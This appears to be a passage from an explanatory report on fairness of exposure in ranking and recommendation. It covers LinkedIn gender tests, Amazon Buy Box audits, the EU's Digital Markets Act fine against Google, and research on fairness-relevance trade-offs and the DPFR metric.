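Other women then changed the name, picture or stated gender on their profiles. Some reported up to 700% more impressions for the same posts, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* The best-known case is Megan Cornish, a mental health professional. GlobeSt's *Women rethink how to be seen on LinkedIn* (2026) reports that her impressions quadrupled within a week of the change, while The Independent reports a 399% rise in post views, which would be nearly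 fivefold.

Sakshi Jain replied for LinkedIn that its algorithm and AI systems do not use demographic information. She could be right about the inputs and the users could still be right about the outcomes, because a language model that never receives a person's gender can still favour subjects or phrases that are more common in men's posts.

The tests can't show whether an author's gender affects a post's exposure. Gallop and Evans controlled the text and the timing, as Wang and Singhal did, but they had four people and one comparison. The men and women also differed in who followed them, how active those followers were and how their recent posts had done. The people with fewer followers did better, but that isn't decisive evidence of a gender effect, because the same thing often happened on Bluesky with no known connection to gender.

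Cornish's test compared one account with itself, which removes differences between people but introduces other differences. Cornish changed the gender setting and also used a chatbot to rewrite the profile and posts in a more "male-coded" style at the same time, so either change could have raised the figures. The test also followed months of falling reach. People tend to try something new when their numbers are unusually low, and unusually low numbers often recover by themselves.

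Publicity also distorts the evidence. Suppose 1,000 women change their stated gender, the change has no effect, and one in twenty happens to get four times her usual impressions that week. Those fifty women are more likely to post their results than the other 950, which can make the change appear to work.

A better test would cost little to organise. A few hundred volunteers could agree on a schedule of posts and use a coin toss to decide which gender each profile displays in a given week, without changing their writing style. Averaging over volunteers and weeks would separate the effect of the gender setting from chance and from changes to the site. A second group could change only their writing style. If style affected exposure and the gender setting didn't, LinkedIn's reply would be accurate, but the complaint would still have some basis.

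### Sellers of the same product

Online shops often provide matched sets because several sellers offer the same product. On Amazon, these sellers compete for the Buy Box, the panel with the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons. The Buy Box names one seller and accounts for more than 80% of sales. Amazon uses an algorithm to choose that seller and is often one of the candidates itself.

*Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) summarises an audit of more than 70,000 of these contests. The researchers ran 100 popular queries in four countries, opened every product on the first page of results, and recorded the winner wherever sellers were competing. They repeated this over two weeks because the winner can change between visits. Amazon won more than 80% of the contests it entered. In India, where Amazon may not sell directly, the count covers two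 joint ventures that sold on its behalf.

Amazon may win because customers prefer to buy from it. To test this, the researchers chose 15 products in each country for which Amazon had won without having the lowest price. They showed 50 people per country the four cheapest offers, with each seller's price, ratings and delivery options, and asked which they would choose. The last two columns of the table compare the answers with the Buy Box results for the same products:

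| Country | Rival sellers that ever won | Amazon's wins at a higher price than a rival's | People choosing Amazon | Buy Boxes Amazon won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 11% | 25% | 54% | 90% |
| US | 13% | 25% | 21% | 92% |
| Germany | 18% | 14% | 20% | 74% |
| France | 26% | 12% | 28% | 83% |

Overall, people chose Amazon 31% of the time, not much more than the 25% expected from picking one of four offers at random. This is fairly strong evidence that the algorithm does not simply follow customers' preferences. But the survey covered only products for which a rival was cheaper, the cases least favourable to Amazon. The participants were also not spending their own money, so they may have cared less about reliable delivery.

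Matching sellers on quality as well as product is difficult because Amazon influences their ratings. If a customer complains about a late delivery that Amazon handled, Amazon may cross out the review and leave it out of the seller's score. Dash and colleagues examined four million reviews of 4,000 sellers. They found that Amazon had crossed out more than half of the reviews with three stars or fewer for sellers whose orders it stores and ships, but never did so for sellers who ship their own orders.

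Sellers who use Amazon's service have the best ratings when the crossed-out reviews are excluded, but fall below independent sellers in India, the US and Germany when those reviews are counted. The policy has some justification, since the seller did not cause the delay, but Amazon does not cross out such reviews for an independent seller whose courier is late. An auditor who compared only sellers with equal ratings would miss this difference in treatment, because it already affects the ratings used to match them.

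Amazon's own brands can't be matched exactly, because no other seller offers them. *When the Umpire is also a Player* (2021) instead compared sponsored and ordinary related-item recommendations on Amazon. It treated the recommendations as a network of links between products and measured how strongly the links favoured Amazon's brands. The sponsored recommendations favoured those brands significantly more than the ordinary ones did.

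This comparison doesn't require deciding which rival product resembles an Amazon one, but its result is only relative, because the ordinary recommendations may also be biased. Sellers win sponsored places by bidding in an auction that Amazon runs. When Amazon wins a place for its own product, it forgoes what another bidder would have paid, but it doesn't pay a competitor, as rival sellers do.

### The European rule on ranking one's own services

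In the European Union, equal treatment of similar items is partly a legal duty. The Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, large companies whose platforms are an important route between businesses and customers. Under Article 6(5), a gatekeeper may not rank its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and must apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. Dash and colleagues point out that ordinary competition law would let a company argue that the benefits of favouring itself outweigh the harm, a defence that Article 6(5) does not allow.

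The rule does not define "similar". The European Commission gave the first detailed interpretation on 23 July 2026, when it fined Google €460 million over its search results. The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for shopping, flights, trains, lodging, local places, translation, sports results and games. The trade publication PPC Land analysed the full text in *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*.

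PPC Land reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, argued that another company's service is similar only if users treat it as an alternative. The Commission disagreed and compares services by their purpose, meaning the tasks they perform and the functions they offer, whether or not customers would switch between them. If one site compares luxury hotels and another compares hostels, few travellers would use one in place of the other, but the Commission's approach would probably count them as similar because both let people filter, compare and book places to stay.

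Comparing what two services do is easier than finding out what users would switch to, which takes surveys or sales data. Comparing functions also avoids the circularity of basing similarity on clicks. But a broad definition of function may require equal prominence for services that users value very differently.

The Commission also defines ranking broadly, to include how often a service appears, how much information accompanies it, whether it has pictures or a special panel, and what users can do with it on the page, according to PPC Land. A weight based on position alone would miss most of this. For example, Google's hotel panel has an interactive map with filters, but a plain link in the next position would get almost the same logarithmic weight. The Commission also doesn't consider it equal treatment if rivals must, without a good reason, become Google's business partners to get the same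 prominence.

In terms of the earlier measures, the rule has a wide similarity threshold and no stated tolerance. The Commission did not have to prove that the lower prominence had harmed anyone. This makes an audit of displays more valuable as evidence, because an outsider can record a results page far more easily than they can measure what a rival lost because of it.

The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, according to its press release *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), which also covers a separate fine over Google's app store. According to PPC Land, Google can comply by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the extra prominence from its own. The Commission described changes that Google was already testing for shopping, hotels and flights as substantial progress. It was still assessing other changes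 and discussing with Google how the same principles should apply to the company's AI-written answers.

Google began introducing a new layout in September. According to Reuters, one specialised search engine gets a prominent place at the top of the page, followed by two others with fewer details. Hotels, airlines and restaurants appear below in a carousel without features such as real-time prices. Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, said the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans". Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* that every figure behind this warning comes from Google.

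The September rollout appears to be the latest public step in the search case. Google filed an appeal later that month (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026), but it concerns a different order.

The new layout may settle the dispute over Google's own services but start another among its rivals, because Google's algorithm decides which rival gets the top place. If three hotel-comparison sites suit a search equally well and always appear in the same order, logarithmic weights give the first 47% of their combined exposure and the third 23%, not counting the extra detail shown for the first. The ban on self-preference does not cover this gap, because none of the three belongs to Google, but the requirement for fair and non-discriminatory conditions might. Rotating equally suitable sites through the top place would give each a third of the exposure.

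## What more equal exposure costs users

Google says that giving rival services more prominence makes search worse for Europeans. Any platform that spreads exposure more evenly could face the same complaint, because it replaces some items with ones the system expects the user to like less. The user's loss depends on how much less the replacements suit them.

### When equal exposure is free

Suppose two users have one slot each. Two reports of the same event each have a relevance of 0.8 to both users, and a chess video has a relevance of 0.2. The system could fill the slots in three ways:

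| Feed | User 1 sees | User 2 sees | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | first report | first report | 1.6 |
| Equal exposure for the two reports | first report | second report | 1.6 |
| Equal exposure for the first report and the video | first report | chess video | 1.0 |

Users lose no relevance when the two reports share the slots, but they lose more than a third of it when a report and the video share them. If the system showed all three items equally often, each would appear twice over three rounds, and the total relevance would be 3.6 instead of 4.8.

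In general, a swap reduces the weighted relevance a user receives by the slot's weight times the difference in relevance between the two items. If the second report had a relevance of 0.78, showing it to user 2 would reduce it by 0.02. Equal exposure for every item is a stricter standard than equal exposure for similar items, so meeting it can never reduce weighted relevance by less.

However, similar items may not suit a user equally well. If the second report were in a language that user 2 reads poorly, its relevance might be 0.3 and the swap would reduce relevance by 0.5, even though a comparison by subject would still pair the two reports. The definition of similarity therefore affects how much relevance users lose as well as the fairness score.

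How much users lose also depends on how much their tastes differ. If user 2 loved chess and had little interest in the event, the most relevant feed would already show the video to user 2 and a report to user 1.

### Varied tastes and unknown tastes

In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) study this effect in a model where each user receives one item, which the system may choose at random. A recommendation benefits the user and the item equally, as a purchase might. They measure a user's benefit as a share of what the user's favourite item would provide, and an item's benefit as a share of what it would get if every user saw it. The system makes the worst-off item's benefit as large as possible, and the cost is how much the worst-off user loses as a result.

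Their simplest example has two items. Suppose half the users value the first item at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, and the other half have the opposite tastes. If every user is shown their favourite, users lose nothing and each item gets 90% of its maximum benefit, the largest share that both can be guaranteed. If all users instead value the first item at 0.9 and the second at 0.1, guaranteeing both items the largest possible share requires showing each half the time, and users get only 56% of the value their favourite would provide.

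Greenwood and colleagues proved a more general result for two groups of users who rank any number of items in opposite orders. Users lose least when the groups are the same size, and they lose more as one group becomes larger than the other. The researchers therefore advise platforms to apply item guarantees across all users together, not separately within groups of like-minded people. They also showed that with two types of user, there is a best solution in which at most one item goes to both types, so item guarantees don't require spreading unpopular items among everybody.

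This works only if the system knows what people like. In an invented example with three items, a third of users value the items at 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and another third value them at 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The rest are new users, split evenly between these two sets of tastes, but the system doesn't know who has which. It therefore estimates each new user's values as the average of the two sets, 0.505, 0.1 and 0.505.

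The middle item is nobody's favourite, but the guarantee requires the system to show it to someone. Showing it to a known user takes a benefit of 1 away from that user's favourite item, while showing it to a new user takes an estimated 0.505 away from one of the other items. The system therefore shows the middle item to new users first. Under the highest guarantee, new users see only the middle item and get 10% of what their favourite would provide, while known users get about 78%. Without a guarantee, the system would show new users one of the other two items, and they would get about 50% on average.

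Greenwood and colleagues proved that when the system doesn't know new users' tastes, the worst-off user loses at most half of their possible benefit without item guarantees, but can lose almost all of it with the highest guarantee. Aiming to help the worst-off user doesn't prevent this, because the system relies on mistaken estimates of users' tastes.

To see whether real preferences behave this way, the researchers built a test recommender for computer science papers on the preprint server arXiv. It estimated each author's interests from the wording of papers they had posted before 2020, and matched those interests with 14,307 papers from 2020. Its scores helped predict which papers the authors later cited. Without fairness guarantees, an average of more than 47% of papers had almost no chance of reaching anyone, even when there were as many users as papers.

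Each experiment used 200 papers and 500 authors. Guaranteeing every paper up to about 90% of the highest possible minimum exposure did fairly little harm to the worst-off author, but the harm rose steeply beyond that. It was greater when all the authors came from one cluster with similar interests, as the theory predicts. A platform may therefore be able to make exposure much fairer with little harm to users if it stops short of the maximum.

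The experiment did not reproduce the worst case for new users. When the researchers treated a random 10% of authors as unknown, those authors got poor recommendations with or without item guarantees, and on average the guarantees did not increase the loss from misjudging their tastes. This is somewhat reassuring, but the researchers calculated the benefit to users from text similarity, not from what people read. The model also recommended only one paper to each person, so its results may not carry over to longer lists.

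Greenwood and colleagues mention a related concern raised by Farastu and others. A system that minimises lost relevance will give less popular items to users with flexible tastes, since they seem to mind least. Those users then bear most of the burden and have a reason to appear choosier than they are.

### Similar relevance with different exposure

Two systems can serve users about equally well but distribute exposure very differently. In their 2023 comparison on Lastfm, Rampisela and colleagues found an NDCG of 0.223 for BPR and 0.219 for MultiVAE, a difference of about 2%. But MultiVAE spread exposure more evenly, with a Jain index of 0.13 versus 0.08 for BPR. A developer who looked only at relevance would choose BPR and might not notice the difference in exposure.

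The October 2026 study by Rampisela and colleagues found the same pattern with a different split of the Lastfm data. It also tested three ways to make existing lists fairer by reordering each user's top 25 items. Greedy substitution starts with the swaps that lose the least predicted relevance. Borda count gives items points for high predicted relevance and for having few displays, then sorts by total points. CombMNZ combines the same two considerations using scores instead of places. The table shows the results for BPR, with MultiVAE's unchanged lists for comparison:

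| Lists | NDCG (higher is better) | Jain (higher is fairer) | Gini (lower is fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 0.252 | 0.058 | 0.910 |
| BPR with greedy substitution | 0.244 | 0.067 | 0.887 |
| BPR with Borda count | 0.173 | 0.151 | 0.827 |
| BPR with CombMNZ | 0.126 | 0.140 | 0.818 |
| MultiVAE | 0.247 | 0.097 | 0.839 |

Borda count lowered BPR's NDCG by 31%, and CombMNZ lowered it by half. Switching from BPR to MultiVAE lowered NDCG by only 2% and achieved a Gini index close to that of Borda count. MultiVAE's unmodified lists were also more relevant and fairer than BPR's lists after greedy substitution. A platform that wants more equal exposure should therefore compare recommenders before reordering the output of its current one.

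Reordering can make exposure more equal without reducing measured relevance. On QK-video, a short-video dataset, reordering ItemKNN's recommendations with Borda count raised their NDCG from 0.009 to 0.011 and cut their Gini index from 0.47 to 0.24. But both NDCG scores are very low, so this mainly shows that the original ranking had little relevance to lose.

Tests like these probably overstate the cost to users because of the missing relevance labels. When a method promotes an obscure song that the user would have enjoyed, the test usually counts it as a mistake.

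### Maximising welfare instead of fixing exposure

A platform can set a rule for exposure and accept whatever it costs users, or it can weigh each gain for an item against the loss to users. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance*, argue for the second approach. Their system chooses rankings that maximise a measure of welfare:

welfare = (1 − λ) × Σ f(benefit to each user) + λ × Σ f(exposure of each item).

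The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much items count compared with users. The function f rises more slowly as exposure grows, so extra exposure is worth more to an item that has little. A later summary, *Fair allocation of exposure in recommender systems* (Do and Usunier, 2023), compares what one more view is worth to a producer with ten views and to a producer with 10 million.

If f is the square root, an item's second display adds 0.41 to its contribution, while its hundredth adds only 0.05. Moving a display from an item with 100 displays to an item with one raises the items' total by 0.36. The system makes the move only if this gain, multiplied by λ, exceeds the weighted loss to users. It will readily swap two near-identical reports but will not show a chess video to someone who dislikes chess unless λ is high.

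Do and colleagues' main theoretical criticism is of the rule that an item's exposure should be proportional to its total relevance. They proved that this rule can make users worse off and exposure less equal at the same time. Suppose user 1 has a relevance of 1 for the first item and 0 for the second, while user 2 has 0.8 for the first and 1 for the second. With one slot each, both users can see their favourite, and the items get equal exposure. The rule would instead give the first item more exposure, because its total relevance is 1.8 and the second item's is 1, so user 2 would sometimes see the less relevant item.

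The first item's total relevance is 1.8 and the second's is 1, so the proportional rule requires exposures of 1.29 and 0.71. To meet it, the system has to show user 2 the less suitable item 29% of the time. This reduces user 2's benefit by about 6% and makes the items' exposure unequal. In the cases Do and colleagues constructed for their proof, strict enforcement can reduce users' total benefit to about five-sixths of what the welfare method achieves.

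This proof does not apply to a plain equal-exposure rule. Do and colleagues acknowledge that trading user benefit for more equal exposure is less of a problem under such a rule, because total exposure is fixed, so whatever one item loses another gains. Users' total benefit is not fixed, so a system could make users more equal by giving the better-served ones worse recommendations, without helping anyone.

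An experiment compared four methods, which were welfare, equal exposure, proportional exposure and a guaranteed minimum for each item. It used Lastfm listening histories from about 1,900 users and 2,500 artists, and treated predicted preferences as users' true preferences. When exposure was very unequal, as shown by a high Gini index, all four methods gave users the same total benefit. When the index was 0.5 or lower, the welfare method gave users more than the other three. But when inequality was measured by the standard deviation of exposure, the equal-exposure method did best, because it was designed to reduce that measure.

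Do and Usunier also report that a method with hard limits on each producer's exposure strongly degraded recommendations in their music simulations, while their own method reduced inequality with little loss in recommendation quality. Their version for live use adds a bonus to the scores of items with little past exposure and then sorts as usual, so it takes about as much computation as an ordinary ranking. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) extends the approach to welfare functions related to the Gini index.

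The welfare method does not use a measure of similarity, but it gives equal exposure to items that suit every user equally well. Swapping two such items changes nothing for users, and because f rises more and more slowly, welfare is highest when their exposure is equal. The method does not force equal exposure on unlike items, nor does it guarantee equal exposure for items that are similar in content but suit users differently.

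The drawback of the welfare method is that people outside the company can't easily check the result. The right amount of exposure depends on λ, f and every user's preferences, so a large gap between two providers might be the best available compromise or a sign of favouritism. If there is a published limit on exposure gaps instead, a provider can compare its exposure with a rival's and see whether the gap exceeds the limit. Such a limit therefore seems better for auditing a feed, although the welfare method seems better for designing one.

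### Variety within a list

Relevance scores usually add up the value of each item separately, which can hide a cost when similar items share a list. Suppose two users have two slots each, and both would value either report of an event at 0.8. After reading one report, they would value the other at only 0.2. Both would value a science story at 0.5. The system could give the two reports equal exposure in two ways:

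| Feed | User 1 sees | User 2 sees | Sum of separate values | Value after allowing for repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports in each list | both reports | both reports | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| One report in each list | first report, science story | second report, science story | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The first feed has a higher ordinary relevance score, although its users would be less satisfied. Equal exposure doesn't require this repetition, because the system can show the reports to different people. In the rearranged five-item feed, for example, each list contains one report of the event and item C.

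Some measures account for repetition. According to Rampisela and colleagues, Parapar and Radlinski extended NDCG on the assumption that users prefer relevant and varied items to relevant but similar ones. This assumption seems right for people reading news but less so for shoppers comparing near-identical headphones, who may want several on the same page.

A rule against repetition can also make exposure less equal. Suppose a feed allows one report of an event per list and always keeps the highest-scoring one. If one report scores 0.80 for every user and another scores 0.79, only the first ever appears. Without the rule, both might have appeared. Choosing at random between reports with nearly equal scores would preserve variety and give each report about half of the event's displays, but it would lower average relevance by 0.005.

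These calculations leave out how people respond over time. Users who find a feed repetitive may leave, and so may providers whose work nobody sees. Do and Usunier note that most fairness research assumes fixed user behaviour, although recommendations can change people's habits. A platform could test the effect on users by randomly assigning some of them to a more equal feed for several months and comparing how often they and other users return. To study whether providers stay, it would also have to randomise which providers get the extra exposure.

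Tubi's change of embeddings sped up the promotion of new titles and slightly raised viewing time. This suggests that helping little-seen items is compatible with more viewing, although Tubi made the change to improve recommendations, not to equalise exposure.

### Scoring relevance and fairness together

A developer comparing several systems may find that one has the best relevance and another the best fairness. *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) proposed Distance to Pareto Frontier (DPFR) for choosing between them. DPFR compares each system with the best combinations of relevance and fairness that the dataset allows.

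One set of lists dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. On Lastfm, for instance, MultiVAE's ordinary lists dominate BPR's lists after greedy substitution. The Pareto frontier consists of the sets of lists that no other set dominates, so moving along it to gain fairness always reduces relevance.

Checking every possible set of lists to find the frontier is impractical. With 100 items and ten slots, there are about 17 trillion possible selections for one user. DPFR therefore uses a shortcut:

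1. It gives each user as many items as possible that the test data label as relevant. When there is a choice, it picks the least displayed ones, and it also uses the least displayed items to fill any spare slots.
2. It finds the most displayed item and replaces it in one user's list, with an item nobody has seen if there is one and otherwise with the least displayed item. It prefers users who would find the replacement relevant, and otherwise starts with those who have the over-shown item lowest in their lists.
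3. It records the relevance and fairness scores after each replacement, and stops when no item has more than an equal share of the slots, rounded up. The recorded pairs of scores trace the frontier.
4. It chooses a reference point on the frontier using a fairness weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 selects the most relevant end, 1 selects the fairest end, and 0.5 selects the point halfway along the frontier's length.
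5. It measures the straight-line distance from each system's scores to the reference point. The closest system is the best.

Consider four users with one slot each and four songs, W, X, Y and Z. The first three users like only W, and the fourth likes only X. Measuring relevance as the share of slots with a liked song, and fairness by the Jain index, gives this frontier:

| Songs shown to the four users | Relevance | Jain |
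|---|---|---|
| W, W, W, X | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| W, W, Y, X | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| W, Z, Y, X | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With a fairness weight of 0.5, the reference point is the middle row. Suppose one recommender shows W to everyone, which gives a relevance of 0.75 and a Jain index of 0.25. Another shows W to the first two users and Z to the others, which gives 0.50 on both. The two scores average 0.50 for each recommender, but the first recommender is 0.42 from the reference point and the second is 0.30 from it. DPFR rates the second higher because that recommender has no large shortfall on either score.

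Rampisela and colleagues illustrate the same point with three models. Model A is the fairest, model B is the most relevant, and model C is in between:

| Model | Average of the two scores (higher is better) | Distance to the reference point (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.550 | 0.582 |
| B | 0.425 | 0.578 |
| C | 0.500 | 0.376 |

Averaging picks A, while DPFR picks C. An average lets a very high fairness score make up for poor relevance. Fairness scores also tend to vary more between systems than relevance scores do, so they often determine how the average ranks the systems. In another of the paper's examples, three models have relevance scores of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92 and fairness scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The average ranks the models in the same order as fairness alone.

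This result depends on the choice of distance. If DPFR added the two shortfalls instead of using straight-line distance, and every system fell below the reference point on both scores, it would rank systems in the same order as their averages, and the frontier would not affect the order. Straight-line distance squares the shortfalls, which penalises a large gap on one score more than two moderate gaps. It also treats a shortfall of 0.1 in NDCG as equal to a shortfall of 0.1 in the Jain index, although there is no particular reason to weight them equally.

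### How DPFR performed

Rampisela and colleagues tested four recommenders on six datasets, using each recommender's original lists and the versions produced by the three reordering methods. The most relevant of these 16 sets of lists was not the fairest on any dataset. DPFR never agreed with a relevance measure on which set was best, and in half the cases it also disagreed with the fairness measure. Existing measures that combine exposure with relevance agreed with a pure relevance or fairness measure 73% of the time.

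DPFR and simple averaging gave different winners in 29% of cases overall. They did so in 58% of cases on Lastfm and in none on a set of Amazon beauty products, where relevance was uniformly poor. In the extended study of October 2026, Rampisela and colleagues also created artificial lists whose relevance ranged from the maximum to zero. On these lists, the two methods' results differed 74% of the time.

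The extended study also checked the shortcut against exhaustive searches on samples of two to five users and at most five items. Both methods produced exactly the same frontier in at least 93% of samples from each dataset. This is good evidence that the shortcut works, although the samples were far smaller than any real catalogue. Tracing the full frontier took between half a minute and 76 minutes on five datasets and about 14 hours on the sixth, which had the most test users. Ranking the systems using only six points on the frontier gave nearly the same order as using the full frontier.

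On QK-video and on Jester, a dataset of jokes, the frontier came close to perfect relevance and perfect fairness at once. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that fair recommendations need not sacrifice relevance. But half the users in these datasets had six or fewer relevant items for ten slots. The version of NDCG used here can still reach 1 when the other slots hold irrelevant items, so the method could fill those slots with whatever items made exposure more equal. Real users might mind what appears there, so they probably lose more than these frontiers suggest.

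Computing the frontier also requires knowing which items each user later chose. On Lastfm it starts at an NDCG of 1, while the best of the 16 sets scored 0.261. Most of that gap comes from the difficulty of predicting taste, which no fairness policy can remove. DPFR can therefore help a platform choose between systems, but the platform can measure how much relevance its own users would lose to fairness by varying the strength of its fairness method and plotting the relevance it actually achieves.

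The fairness weight also needs to be chosen carefully. Even at a weight of 0 or 1, DPFR reflects both scores because it measures distance in both directions. Changing the weight makes little difference when the frontier is short or the systems have almost the same relevance. Rampisela and colleagues suggest choosing a weight at which the ranking by DPFR agrees about equally with the rankings by relevance and by fairness. They also offer the simpler option of setting a minimum relevance, such as an NDCG of 0.8, and using the fairest point on the frontier that meets it. This option seems easier to defend in public because it makes explicit how much relevance users may lose.

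DPFR works best with Jain, entropy or the Gini index, all of which ignore similarity between items. Its frontier therefore shows how much relevance users lose as exposure becomes more equal across the whole catalogue. An auditor concerned with similar items could instead build a frontier by replacing over-shown items only with similar ones and scoring the results with a measure that compares similar pairs. In the two-user example with the event reports, that frontier would be a single point, because giving each report one slot achieves full fairness with no loss of relevance. Rampisela and colleagues did not test DPFR with a measure that compares similar pairs.
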